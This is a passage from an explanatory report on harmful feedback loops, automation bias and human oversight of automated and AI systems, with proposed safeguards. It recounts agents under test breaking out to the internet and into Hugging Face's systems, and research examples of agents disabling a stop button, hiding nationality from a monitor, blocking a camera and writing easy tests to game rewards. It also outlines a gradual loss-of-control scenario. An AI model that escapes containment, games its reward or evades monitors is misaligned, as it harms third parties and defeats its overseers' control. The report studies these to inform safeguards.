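These comparisons are between studies that used different models, tasks and definitions of harm, so they can't establish how much each difference contributed. The strongest evidence comes from changes within a single study, such as when gains failed to carry over after agents optimised one safety test instead of several. Repeating Shao and colleagues' programming experiment with refusals included in the score would directly test the first explanation. They instead added a warning to the prompt, telling the agent to treat its memories as references, not rules. Refusals rose from 54.4 to 66.9 per cent, still far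 below the original 99.4.

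## Why do people intervene late, and can intervening make things worse?

A person has to get through several stages to interrupt a harmful loop, and each takes time. Earlier cases include a delay at every stage.

| Stage | What can delay it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A signal of the harm appears | The measurement registers the harm late or not at all | The factory's output fell short only in the sixth month |
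| Someone notices it | The signal goes to people who aren't looking for it | Knight's system sent 97 emails of a kind that staff did not usually read |
| They understand it | Several causes could explain the same signal | AWS's engineers needed almost two hours after repairing the database to find a measure that helped |
| They have the authority to act | Nobody has settled who may stop the system, or when | Knight had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect from the market |
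| They act | The controls are out of reach | Summer Yue couldn't stop her agent by phone and had to run to the computer |
| The action takes effect | Damage or a backlog remains | AWS began throttling at 4:14 a.m. and had restored every lease by 5:28 |

### What a delay costs

Suppose the first cycle does one unit of harm and the loop gain is *g*. After *n* cycles the total is

1 + *g* + *g*² + … + *g*ⁿ⁻¹ = (*g*ⁿ − 1)/(*g* − 1),

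or simply *n* if the gain is 1.

| Loop gain | Total harm after 24 cycles | After 48 cycles |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 9.2 | 9.9 |
| 1 | 24 | 48 |
| 1.1 | 88 | 960 |

At a gain of 1.1, waiting 48 cycles instead of 24 makes the total almost eleven times as large, and about half of the 960 units come from the last seven cycles. At a gain of 0.9, the second 24 cycles add less than one unit, so an operator has time to find the cause.

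The delays at the six stages add up, so saving a cycle at any stage reduces the harm by the same amount, whether through an earlier alarm or a faster stop button. If each stage takes four cycles and the gain is 1.1, removing the delay at one stage reduces the harm from 88 units to 57.

### Watching a system that usually works

Designers of industrial plants often automate the normal running and leave a person to watch for trouble. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that people are bad at this job. She cited vigilance studies, going back to 1950, in which even highly motivated people could not concentrate for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happened. Making operators write down the readings doesn't solve the problem, because people can copy numbers without taking them in. Alarms help, but somebody then has to notice if an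 alarm stops working, and a panel full of flashing lights is more confusing than useful.

An operator who notices a problem still has to understand it. Bainbridge reported that people who ran plants by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who suddenly has to take over from an automatic system doesn't have that time. In a loop with one cycle a minute and a gain of 1.1, the harm per cycle grows more than seventeenfold in half an hour.

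Operators also can't check a computer's decisions as it makes them if it works faster than they do and takes more factors into account, so they can only judge whether the results look acceptable. Bainbridge's last irony was that the most reliable systems may need the most investment in training, because their operators get the least practice at dealing with faults.

In her short paper, she argues from other people's research rather than an experiment of her own. Researchers later named the difficulty the *out-of-the-loop performance problem*, a term that appears in the title of a 1995 paper by Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris. It means that people who have handed over control understand the system's state less well and are less able to step in when it fails.

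A related problem is *automation bias*, the tendency to accept an automated system's output without checking it. People may do nothing because the system gave no warning (an *omission error*) or follow its wrong advice despite evidence against it (a *commission error*). *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) describes how London police using live facial recognition judged its matches to be correct three times as often as they actually were. Reviews of earlier experiments found that the bias persists even after training and explicit instructions to verify the system's output.

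### Checking the work of AI agents

A recent experiment shows where people's checks fail. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, asked 36 people each to complete six short programming tasks with an AI coding agent. In two tasks the agent's code was correct, in two it had a fault that made the supplied tests fail, and in two it had a *silent defect*, which the supplied tests did not reveal. The instructions warned participants that these tests covered only basic functions.

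Participants fixed the silent defect in 28 of the 71 tasks with usable results.

| What happened | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Relied on the supplied tests alone | 6 |
| Made only general checks, such as asking the agent to check its code | 23 |
| Tested for a plausible problem, but the wrong one | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect but did not recognise it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect but did not manage to fix it | 4 |
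| Fixed the defect | 28 |

In one task, the program had to keep a running total of a customer's charges, but the agent's version ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example could not reveal this error. A participant who entered a charge and an equal refund would have seen a balance above zero and known that something was wrong.

People who missed a defect usually felt confident. In 34 of the 43 failures, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5, and average confidence was only slightly higher when they succeeded. Asking an operator "Are you sure?" would have caught few of these mistakes. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they didn't, but some of the extra time must have gone into the repair.

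A visible failure may make people more careful, though perhaps only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a task with failed tests, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. Dissanayake and colleagues treat this result as suggestive, because the second figure comes from only six people and the tasks varied greatly in difficulty. Participants improved after seeing their results halfway through the experiment, from 10 of 36 defects fixed to 18 of 35.

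These participants were checking finished work, and no harm was growing while they checked. Someone supervising a running agent also has to keep up with it. In *Understanding User Experiences of Computer Use Agents* (2025), people watched agents operate websites. Many watched closely but still lost track of whether the agent was running, had stopped or was waiting for them, and many missed quick actions such as adding an item to a shopping cart.

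Supervision can still help. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) studied web pages designed to manipulate users, for instance with hidden terms or misleading default choices. In 14 of 16 tasks, people were less likely to fall for the manipulation when supervising an agent. They often avoided it by ending the task as soon as the agent did something unexpected, which has few consequences when the task is an online purchase. They also paid less attention to parts of the page that the agent wasn't using.

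### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets. OpenAI had intended to keep the agents off the internet. The dates below come from OpenAI's technical report, and times are in UTC.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| About 26 May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using the internet without permission |
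| 27 June | A monitoring alert leads staff to one of the hacking tests. The on-call staff advise that there is no need to stop it |
| 5 July | A second alert leads staff to discover that agents have taken control of an internal service. OpenAI takes the service offline |
| 7 July | The hacking tests resume |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into parts of Hugging Face's systems |
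| 16 July | Hugging Face announces that it has had a security incident |
| 19 July, 12:03 | A monitoring alert reports unusual activity inside OpenAI |
| 19 July, 17:37 | Staff begin stopping the tests |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds evidence linking its agents to the intrusion, informs Hugging Face and blocks new runs of the test |

The alert that led OpenAI to stop the tests came about eleven and a half days after the agents got back onto the internet. Staff began stopping the tests five and a half hours after the alert, and in that time agents gained further access to OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI's summary dates the first containment measures to 20 July, but its detailed timeline shows staff stopping tests the evening before.

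The shutdown came too late to limit the intrusion into Hugging Face. About 700 agents took part, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety group. It found that many of the agents' runs had ended by the morning of 12 July, including those of every central coordinator the investigators identified. Activity against Hugging Face then fell sharply, a week before OpenAI knew its agents were involved.

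The earlier warnings had passed the first two stages, since the signals appeared and people noticed them. On 27 June, staff traced the alert to the right test. After the second alert, the leaders in charge of incidents did not realise how much it mattered that the agents were communicating with each other. OpenAI fixed the weaknesses it had found and restarted the tests within two days.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concluded that OpenAI had missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. OpenAI accepts that, with hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. It is now defining which behaviour staff must escalate and who may decide to pause a test. These changes address the stages of understanding and authority. Judging the on-call staff fairly would also require knowing how many similar alerts had turned out to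 be harmless.

### When stopping makes things worse

Acting hastily can add to the harm if the person has misread the cause, and people may rush because delay can also be very harmful. Knight's staff misread the cause when they removed the working code from seven servers. Bainbridge described a similar difficulty for an operator who has just taken control of a plant. If the readings stay bad, the operator may not be able to tell whether the process is faulty or the last correction was a mistake.

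People can also correct too strongly. In studies that Bainbridge cited, experienced operators brought a process to a new setting smoothly and with few actions, while inexperienced ones made it swing back and forth around the target. This skill fades without use, so an expert who has spent years watching an automatic system may handle it like a beginner.

By one account, the AI supervisor in the hospital study also worsened the swings it was supposed to reduce. An operator who must work from old readings, like the greenhouse controller, can make swings less likely by correcting only part of the error at a time.

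An interruption can also remove something that was limiting the harm. Bainbridge pointed out that automatic control can "camouflage" a fault by compensating for it until it no longer can. For example, if a cooling pipe is slowly becoming blocked, the controller might keep the temperature steady by raising the pump from 40 to 95 per cent of its maximum speed. An operator could not detect the problem from the temperature alone, and might mistake the pump's high speed for a runaway and switch the pump off. The temperature would then rise sharply.

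Even the correct intervention can have a harmful side effect. On the Ethiopian Airlines flight, the cutout switches stopped MCAS but also disabled the electric switches that the pilots needed to reverse its last nose-down adjustment.

Bainbridge thought the choice between a person and an automatic response depended largely on how much time there is to respond. A person can shut down a process by hand if it can safely run for several minutes while they work out what is happening. If a failure develops within seconds, the response has to be automatic. She argued that nobody should build the process if no reliable automatic response is possible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable.

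### Does requiring human oversight help?

Many governments rely on a person to catch an automated system's mistakes. Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, examined 41 laws, bills, guidelines and other documents on human oversight of government algorithms. Some restrict fully automated decisions, some require that officials be free to overrule the algorithm, and some require "meaningful" oversight without defining it.

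Green's first criticism is that most research suggests people can't do what these policies expect of them. They accept bad advice from algorithms and reject good advice, and explanations of an algorithm's result can make them trust it more even when it is wrong. In several parts of the United States, judges often overruled algorithms' recommendations to release defendants before trial, which increased the number of people in jail. They were also often harsher towards Black defendants than white defendants with the same risk score.

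Green also argues that an ineffective safeguard can do harm by making a flawed system seem acceptable. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider scores from COMPAS, an algorithm that estimates a defendant's risk of reoffending, when passing sentence. The court was worried about errors and bias in the scores but relied on judges to use their discretion. Green thinks that, given those doubts, it should have kept the scores out of sentencing until they improved. He adds that oversight rules shift blame from the agency that chose the system and the supplier that designed it to front-line staff who have little power to change it.

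He wants the algorithms to be supervised. He proposes that before an agency can start using an algorithm, it should have to justify the use in writing, provide evidence that the planned oversight works, and get approval after a public review.

Green's evidence is about people judging one decision at a time, so it doesn't directly show whether people can halt a running process. Harmful loops may be even harder for people to catch, because the harm may not be visible in any single decision. A doctor who reviewed each of the cancer clinic's treatment decisions would see a poor prognosis every time but no sign of the 25 extra deaths.

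Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, consider the evidence mixed. They cite studies in which operators did find a system's errors, and one method that improves how work is divided between the system and a person. The system produces a short list of answers that very probably includes the right one. If the list has only one answer, the system acts on it. Otherwise, a person chooses from the list. On certain tasks, people who chose from such a list were more accurate than people who could choose any answer.

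According to Sterz and colleagues, a person can oversee a system effectively only under four conditions:

- *causal power*: the person can actually change what the system does or the effects it has, which a broken stop button does not allow;
- *epistemic access*: the person knows enough about the risk and how to reduce it;
- *self-control*: the person can decide on an action and carry it out, which includes being able to stay attentive;
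- *fitting intentions*: the person wants to reduce the risk.

These conditions help to explain the failures above. OpenAI's on-call staff could apparently have had the test stopped on 27 June, but they did not know enough about the danger. An operator whose job is dull enough to make anyone's mind wander lacks self-control in this sense, however conscientious they are. But the conditions don't show how many real jobs can meet them, and Green is pessimistic about this.

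Article 14 of the EU's AI Act calls for effective human oversight of high-risk systems. In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI* explains that overseers are expected to detect errors and discriminatory results. The Act also requires suppliers to make overseers aware of automation bias. *Automation bias in the AI Act* objects that the law does too little about design and working conditions, which also cause the bias. The experiments in which the bias persisted after training support this objection.

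Sterz and colleagues agree with Green that putting a person in charge of a system isn't enough to ensure it is supervised. The main difference is that Sterz and colleagues give designers and employers conditions to work towards, while Green would keep a government algorithm out of use until the agency had evidence that the people overseeing it could do the job.

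## How can a loop be stopped, or kept from starting?

People often notice a harmful loop late, so it helps to have safeguards that work before anyone notices. These safeguards can control what the system measures, the size and number of its actions, the time between cycles, or what the system learns from its results.

### Leaving some cases alone

If a loop has no outside measurement, the operator can often create one by exempting a random share of cases from the system's action. Suppose a bank's fraud filter marks 5,000 payments a month as suspicious and blocks them all. The bank can't tell how many were legitimate, because it never sees what would have happened to a blocked payment. If it lets a random 2 per cent through, and 70 of those 100 payments turn out to be legitimate, it can estimate that the filter is blocking roughly 3,500 legitimate payments a month. The other 30 are frauds,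 and at an average of £200 each they cost £6,000. The exemptions also give a wrongly blocked shop a chance to build up the record of legitimate payments that it needs to get unblocked.

Leaving some cases alone for comparison fails if the system's effects spread to them. For example, if a pricing program raises prices in most shops and rivals follow, prices also rise in the shops without the program, so the comparison understates the effect. A small harm may also go undetected if the comparison group is small, and withholding the treatment would sometimes be wrong. An operator who can't leave cases alone may still be able to correct for the loop's influence on the data, as in the proposed remedy for police patrol records.

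### Limits on size, rate and number

A limit works even if nobody knows that anything is wrong. An operator who caps both the harm per action and the number of actions also caps the total harm, whatever the loop gain. A rate limit gives people time to step in, but doesn't cap the total.

Limiting how much the program may change can also expose a problem earlier, as in the factory that cancelled maintenance. With a gain of 1.5 and 10 hours of ordinary wear a month, breakdowns rose to 100 hours and output first fell short in the fourth month. If the program may cancel only 10 hours of maintenance a month, breakdowns level off at 25 hours and output falls short in the second month. The manager will dislike the early shortfall but will see the problem while it is still small.

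A limit must apply where the action happens. Knight Capital had not linked its $2 million limit to the program sending the orders. Its unwanted positions grew by an average of nearly $150 million a minute, so a working limit would have tripped in about a second.

The hard part is choosing the limit. If it is too high, it does little, and if it is too low, it blocks legitimate surges, which tempts staff to raise it or switch it off.

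### The redesigned 737 MAX software

After the Lion Air crash, the US aviation regulator, the FAA, at first relied on pilots to handle the failure. According to the FAA (2020), its analysis indicated that an average crew with no prior knowledge of the failure could handle it using existing procedures. On 7 November 2018 the FAA ordered crews to follow a revised emergency procedure as an interim measure. The Ethiopian Airlines aircraft crashed four months later.

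The FAA then required a design in which safe flight after any foreseeable stabiliser failure would not depend on how quickly the crew carried out an emergency procedure. Boeing changed MCAS, the software that had repeatedly pushed the nose down, in three main ways.

| | Original software | Redesigned software |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement | Used one angle-of-attack sensor | Compares both sensors, and turns MCAS off for the rest of the flight if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees for a set time |
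| Repeats | Could push again five seconds after the pilot released the trim switch | Allows one activation per high-angle event, and resets only when the angle has fallen well below the threshold |
| Total movement | Moved the stabiliser by a further increment each time, wherever it already was | Stops while the crew can still control the aircraft's pitch with the control column alone |

On the two flights that crashed, the sensors disagreed by about 21 and 59 degrees, so the comparison would have turned MCAS off. If both sensors were wrong by the same amount, the comparison would not detect the error, but the limit on repeats would still apply. One activation can move the stabiliser by at most 2.5 degrees, which takes about nine seconds at the software's rate of 0.27 degrees a second. That is roughly as long as one uninterrupted push on those flights. If the pilot interrupts the push with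 the trim switches, MCAS can then move the stabiliser only by what remains of the 2.5 degrees. The crew can still turn MCAS off with the cutout switches.

Comparing two sensors can show that one is wrong, but not which one, so the software disables MCAS and a related speed-control function for the rest of the flight. This is acceptable because MCAS matters only in conditions where the aircraft doesn't normally fly. The same remedy would work poorly for a system that an aircraft needs throughout the flight.

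The FAA spent more than 60,000 hours on its review and concluded that the changes dealt with the design problems behind both accidents. It had approved the original design, so its conclusion is not fully independent. But it invited other countries' regulators to evaluate the changes, and appointed a board of experts who had played no part in the first approval.

### Staged release

An operator can also control how soon the next cycle begins and how many cases it affects. In a *staged release*, a company tries a new version on perhaps 1 per cent of users, waits, and extends it if nothing goes wrong, so a serious fault harms few people. This delays the full release, and each stage has to last longer than the harm takes to appear.

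Staged release catches harmful feedback less reliably than ordinary faults, because the feedback may depend on how many people use the system. Suppose a house-price model has a loop gain of 1.2 when every buyer uses it, and the gain is proportional to the share of buyers who do. In a trial with 10 per cent of buyers, the gain is only 0.12 and errors die out quickly. The loop becomes unstable once about 83 per cent of buyers use the model, so a trial covering half the market would still look safe. The company could detect the risk by measuring the gain at each stage and checking whether it rises with use.

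### Automatic pauses in markets

After the flash crash, US share markets adopted their own rules for automatic pauses. Since 2013, each share has had a price band based on its average price over the previous five minutes. If the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading in that share pauses for at least five minutes. Separate rules stop trading across the whole market for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 index falls 7 per cent below the previous day's close, except late in the day. Trading stops again at 13 per cent, and at 20 per cent it ends for the day. The fall during the flash crash, on 6 May 2010, would have crossed the 7 per cent level.

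A known threshold for halting trading can create a loop of its own. Traders who fear that a halt will trap them may sell before it starts, and their sales push the price towards the threshold. Economists call this the *magnet effect*. In January 2016, China introduced a rule that paused trading for 15 minutes after a 5 per cent fall and ended it for the day after a 7 per cent fall. On both 4 and 7 January, the fall reached 7 per cent within minutes of the pause ending, and regulators then suspended the rule.

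The US halts seem to have worked better than China's. On four days in March 2020 the market fell far enough to trigger the first halt, at 7 per cent, but it never reached the second, at 13 per cent. A working group set up by the exchanges concluded that the halts had calmed trading without causing harm, although the exchanges were in effect judging their own rules. The gap between the first two levels is three times as wide as China's was, which leaves more room for selling to slow down. Neither case shows whether halts calm prices or draw them towards the halt level, because nobody can rerun the same day without the rule.

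Pausing trading in individual shares can also make funds that hold them harder to price, because traders work out what a fund is worth from the shares it holds. This happened on 24 August 2015, when US exchanges paused trading nearly 1,300 times in fewer than 500 shares and funds.

### Stops that stay on

Market pauses end automatically because traders can use the time to supply the missing orders. If a fault would remain after a pause, it is safer to use a *latched stop*, which keeps the system off until a person resets it. The redesigned MCAS latches off when its sensors disagree, so the crew don't have to do anything to keep it off.

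A latched stop makes false alarms more disruptive, because service stays down until someone resets it. It is also suitable only for systems that are safe when stopped, which rules out a cooling pump, for example. People can undermine the latch by resetting it without finding the cause of the stop, so the operator should decide in advance what evidence a restart requires.

### When a system learns from being interrupted

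A stop button has a further problem if the system is still learning, because the system also learns from the interruptions. Orseau and Armstrong (2016), in *Safely Interruptible Agents*, give the example of a warehouse robot trained by reinforcement learning. It earns a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying in a box from outside. On half of its trips outside it rains, so a person shuts the robot down and carries it inside, and it earns nothing. A trip outside therefore earns 0.5 on average, and the robot learns to stay indoors, although its owner cares more about the boxes outside.

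A robot could also learn to disable its stop button. Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017) built a small test of this in *AI Safety Gridworlds*. An agent gets 50 points for reaching a goal and loses a point for every step. The direct route crosses a square where, half the time, an interruption holds the agent until the trial ends after 100 steps. A detour lets it press a button that disables the interruption. If the direct route takes 10 steps and the detour 14 (numbers invented here), the direct route scores 40 half the time and −100 the other half, an average of −30. The detour always scores 36. An agent that only maximises its score will therefore disable the interruption, even if it has no fear of being switched off.

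Orseau and Armstrong treat an interruption as a temporary change in the agent's behaviour rather than in its surroundings. When someone presses the button, the agent follows a separate *interruption policy*, such as "stop moving". They call an agent *safely interruptible* if, despite such interruptions, it learns to behave as if nobody would ever interrupt it again.

Whether this happens depends on how the agent learns. *Q-learning*, a standard method, updates its estimate *Q*(*s*, *a*) of the value of action *a* in situation *s* towards

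*r* + γ · max *Q*(*s′*, *a′*),

where *r* is the immediate reward, *s′* is the next situation and γ, between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of later rewards. The maximum is over all the actions *a′* available next, so the agent credits each step with the best action that could follow. *Sarsa*, a similar method, uses the action that actually follows.

Suppose γ = 0.9 and nothing after the first box counts. Going outside earns nothing itself but lets the robot carry a box worth 1. Q-learning gives going outside a value of 0.9 even if half the trips are interrupted, because carrying the box is still the best available action. Sarsa averages the interrupted and uninterrupted trips, which gives 0.45. Sorting is worth 0.6, so the Q-learning robot keeps going out and the Sarsa robot stays in.

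Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning is safely interruptible under certain conditions and show that a simple change makes Sarsa safely interruptible too. They also prove that even an ideal agent that no real computer could run can be made safely interruptible. This counters the claim that a sufficiently intelligent agent must resist being shut down.

The proof for Q-learning has demanding conditions. It assumes a finite number of situations, each reachable from every other, so the agent can't make an irreversible mistake. The agent must also keep trying every action, which it couldn't do if the button always worked, so the button must sometimes fail at first and become reliable only with time. In one schedule that satisfies the proof, the chance that the button fails after *n* visits to a situation is 1/√*n*. This is 10 per cent after 100 visits and 1 per cent after 10,000, which few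 operators would accept in an emergency stop on a dangerous machine.

Safe interruptibility also assumes that the reward is correct. The robot doesn't learn that going out in the rain is a mistake, so someone has to carry it back every time. If the reward is wrong, interruptions limit the damage but don't correct the behaviour. The proof for Q-learning also doesn't cover *policy gradient* methods, which developers often use to train language models. Leike and colleagues say these methods are not safely interruptible as they stand, though a simple modification sometimes makes them so.

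### Rewarding a step by its forecast worth

Reinforcement learning normally rewards an early action for everything that follows from it. This lets an agent learn long plans, including plans to influence its own score. Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA), a method from Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), instead trains each step on its immediate reward and an overseer's forecast of how useful the step will be. The forecast must not depend on what actually happens later.

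In the first experiment, a language model (Gemini 1.5 Flash) wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote a program to pass them. Correct tests earned a reward even if they were too easy, and this reward had a tenth of the weight of the reward for passing them. If a thorough set of tests and an easy set are both fully correct, and the program passes 60 per cent of the thorough set and all of the easy set, the model earns more reward with the easy set.

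| | Reward for the tests | Reward for the program | What ordinary training credits to the tests | What MONA credits to the tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thorough tests | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| Easy tests | 0.1 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 0.1 |

Ordinary training favours the easy tests. MONA gives the model no reason to prefer either set of tests, which removes the incentive to cheat even if the overseer would not recognise the cheating. In the experiment, ordinary training produced easy tests and poor programs. The model trained with MONA earned a lower measured reward but wrote better programs, as judged by separate, high-quality tests. The starting point was somewhat artificial, because the researchers had told the model to begin as a "bad programmer" to leave room for improvement.

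In the second experiment, the model summarised a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected the application using only the summary. The researchers had built the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer. With ordinary training, the model learned to encode nationality in the summary's tone. For example, it described a Welsh applicant's finances favourably and an otherwise identical English applicant's with suspicion. A monitor that looked for mentions of nationality found almost nothing. With MONA, changing an applicant's nationality had no effect on the model's performance, which was about as good as possible without that information.

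The third experiment used a simple grid in which an agent earned 1 point for each box it pushed into a hole and lost 0.01 points per step. A camera ended the trial when it detected a box going in. An agent that planned far ahead blocked the camera with one box so that it could push both in. The second point was worth up to 100 extra steps. With MONA, the agent pushed in one box and did not block the camera.

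The choice of forecast matters. In one variation on the loan task, Farquhar and colleagues scored each summary by giving it to a fixed copy of the model and checking the resulting loan decision. The agent again learned to hide signals of nationality in its summaries, because the score depended on an outcome that those signals could influence. They also tried an auction task, but ordinary training did not lead to stable cheating, so they couldn't test whether MONA helps there.

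MONA's main drawback is that an agent won't learn good plans if the overseer can't foresee their value. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a move by the Go program AlphaGo that looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant. They don't estimate how large this loss is in general. In the grid, the agent needed to plan further ahead when the forecasts were less accurate, and planning further ahead made cheating more likely.

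The method also doesn't prevent cheating within a single step, such as writing a program that recognises each test and returns the stored answer. Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA for the systems of early 2025, because developers could still detect and correct most cheating in other ways. That advice depends on how well developers can monitor their agents, and OpenAI's delay in tracing the Hugging Face intrusion suggests that they can't always rely on monitoring.

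### What the law requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, on human oversight, requires suppliers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can override a result or halt the system in a safe state. For high-risk systems that keep learning after release, Article 15 requires suppliers to eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs, and to deal with any such feedback loops. This requirement wouldn't apply to software that repeats a harmful action without learning, such as Knight's order program.

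These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. An amending law that took effect in July postponed them to 2 December 2027 for most high-risk uses, such as hiring and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules. The National Law Review reported the new dates in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

Two members of the US House of Representatives introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) on 23 July, days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face intrusion. Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* explains that it would cover systems whose development used more than $100 million of computing power, if the company offers the system to outside users and earns at least $500 million a year from it. Such companies would have to keep the ability to restrict, slow or shut down their models. The Secretary of Homeland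 Security could order them to use it after certain incidents, for example if a system sabotaged an instruction to shut down, or if its unintended conduct caused ten deaths or $100 million of damage. The order would have to be proportionate, and the company would carry it out.

Under a proposed US law, ignoring an emergency order could cost a company up to $20 million a day, according to Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026). The article quotes Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a US think tank, who doubts that the government could use the law quickly enough to stop an intrusion. He also fears that companies would meet the legal minimum and stop competing on safety. Semafor's *US lawmakers propose AI kill switch bill* raises the technical problem that a capable model might copy itself elsewhere or disable the switch.

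The intrusion that prompted the bill supports Thierer's first doubt. Most of the activity against Hugging Face had ended a week before OpenAI knew that its agents were involved, so nobody would have known whom to order to stop. The agents were also running on models under internal test, and Anadolu Agency's description doesn't make clear whether the bill would cover a model with no outside users. The bill would still settle in advance who may order a shutdown and ensure that the company can carry it out, which would matter in a longer incident. In August 2026, Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement in AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) listed the bill as under deliberation and recorded no step after its introduction.

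### Choosing safeguards for one pipeline

Suppose an electricity supplier wants an AI agent to chase overdue bills. Every night the agent reads the balances of 4,000 overdue accounts and decides who to remind, who to charge a £10 late fee and whose supply to cut off. Once a week it rewrites its own instructions and keeps the version that collected the most money within seven days.

A fee raises the balance, which can lead to another fee the next night. After 90 nights, a £60 debt could become £960. The weekly score would also miss customers who pay quickly by borrowing and then fall further behind.

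The supplier should start by leaving late fees out of the balance that the agent reads, so that one fee can't cause the next. This takes a few hours of programming. The billing system, which the agent can't alter, should also block more than two fees per account. With that limit, wrongly charged fees can't exceed £80,000 even if everything else fails, and the supplier can refund them.

Cutting off a household's electricity can do harm that a refund can't repair, so the agent should only be able to propose it. A person needs perhaps ten minutes to check each proposal, so checking 20 takes more than three hours. If there were 200 a day, people would end up approving them without really checking, so the billing system should accept no more than 20 proposals a day.

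To find harms that nobody has thought of, the supplier can choose 400 accounts at random and send them only standard letters. If about 30 per cent of customers are still in debt after 90 days, the typical error in comparing this group with the other accounts is 2.4 percentage points. A five-point difference would probably show up, but a two-point one could easily go unnoticed. If the agent normally collects £5 more per account each month than the letters do, the comparison costs £2,000 a month.

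Testing every new set of instructions for 90 days would reduce the agent's 52 revisions a year to four. The supplier could let the agent change the wording of reminders weekly, since a bad reminder does little harm, and require the 90-day test only for changes to who pays a fee.

The billing system also needs a latched stop. If the agent normally charges about 100 fees a night, the system could block its access at 200 and send standard letters until a manager restores access. A price rise might trip the stop when nothing is wrong, but the only harm would be a few days of standard letters.

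The supplier then has to decide how to score the nights when the agent was stopped. If they count as nights with no income, the weekly selection favours instructions that keep the agent just below 200 fees. If they are left out, the selection favours reckless instructions, because their worst nights aren't counted. A manager should therefore review any version of the instructions that tripped the stop before the agent can use it again, whatever its score.

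## Could such a loop cause a catastrophe?

The electricity supplier's safeguards capped the damage from wrongly charged fees at £80,000. Some AI researchers worry about loops with no such cap, which could end in catastrophe, meaning lasting harm to society as a whole, such as mass death or a permanent loss of people's control over their own institutions. Their argument depends on four premises, each of which has already held somewhere on a smaller scale.

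| Premise | Observed | Still conjecture |
|---|---|---|
| The loop acts on a very large scale | In the flash crash, automated trading moved the whole US share market within minutes | One loop that affects most of society at once |
| Its harm is irreversible or spreads | The two 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people | Damage from which a society couldn't recover |
| Its measurements don't show the harm in time | Leaded petrol passed every engine test while its harm took years to appear | Harm that no outside measurement reveals in time either |
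| People can't interrupt it, or don't | Most of the agents' activity against Hugging Face ended a week before OpenAI knew about it | A system that people can't stop even when they understand the danger |

No known loop has met all four conditions at the scale of a society. The likelihood of one doing so depends on whether the conditions tend to occur together. Suppose each condition holds for one automated loop in ten. If the conditions are independent, all four hold for one loop in 10,000. But people are slow to stop a harm they can't see, so the last two conditions may usually occur together. If they always did, all four would hold for one loop in 1,000.

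### A society that optimises what it can measure

The best-known version of the argument doesn't require a sudden accident. In *What failure looks like* (2019), Paul Christiano starts from the fact that machine learning can try a huge number of strategies and keep those that score well. This works for goals that people can measure quickly, such as persuading someone to vote for a candidate, but not for helping that person decide whether the candidate would make society better, because there is no quick way to score that.

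Christiano expects powerful systems to widen this gap. Companies would increasingly profit by manipulating customers and capturing regulators. For a while, people would notice the problems, choose better proxies and add restrictions. As the systems became more complex, these repairs would become too hard for people, so they would automate them too, and the automated repairs would also need measurable goals. Eventually, millions of systems would resist attempts at large reforms that threatened their goals.

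The repairs are what this report calls negative feedback, and Christiano claims that they weaken as the harm grows. People might never all agree that things had gone wrong, because they really would be getting richer for a time. A country that stopped alone would fall behind the others. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Christiano said that people would eventually be unable to undo the changes, because almost everyone "doing anything in the world" would oppose undoing them, and most of those would by then be AI systems.

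*Keep humans in the loop*, by Elliot Mckernon and Justin Shovelain, points out that workers object to orders that would hurt someone, and that managers and voters sometimes respond. Replacing people with machines would weaken this check. An army of autonomous weapons, for example, is less constrained by people's willingness to take part.

There is good evidence for the start of this scenario. The coding agent that replaced a compiler with a table of stored answers pursued a measurable goal at the expense of the real one. The later steps are conjecture, and there is some historical evidence against them. Leaded petrol met the first three conditions fairly well, but governments eventually banned it for cars. *Critiquing "What failure looks like"*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, points out that the argument assumes the gap between easy and hard goals will be much larger for machine learning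 than for human institutions, which have always pursued proxies. Nobody has measured this gap. The reply's author doubts that the scenario is likely enough to worry about, but doesn't call any of the objections decisive.

### The case for restricting closed loops

Gordon Seidoh Worley's *Dangers of Closed-Loop AI* proposes keeping people able to interrupt automated systems. In control theory, an *open-loop* system carries out its plan whatever the results, while a *closed-loop* system uses feedback from them. An open-loop machine that makes too few paperclips goes on making too few until a person improves it, which gives that person a chance to ask whether more paperclips are a good idea. A closed-loop machine can improve itself without anyone considering that question. Worley therefore suggests a moratorium on autonomous systems with no human in the loop, especially AI systems that improve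 themselves or train other AI systems. He guesses that this would make people perhaps 20 per cent safer, but gives no calculation.

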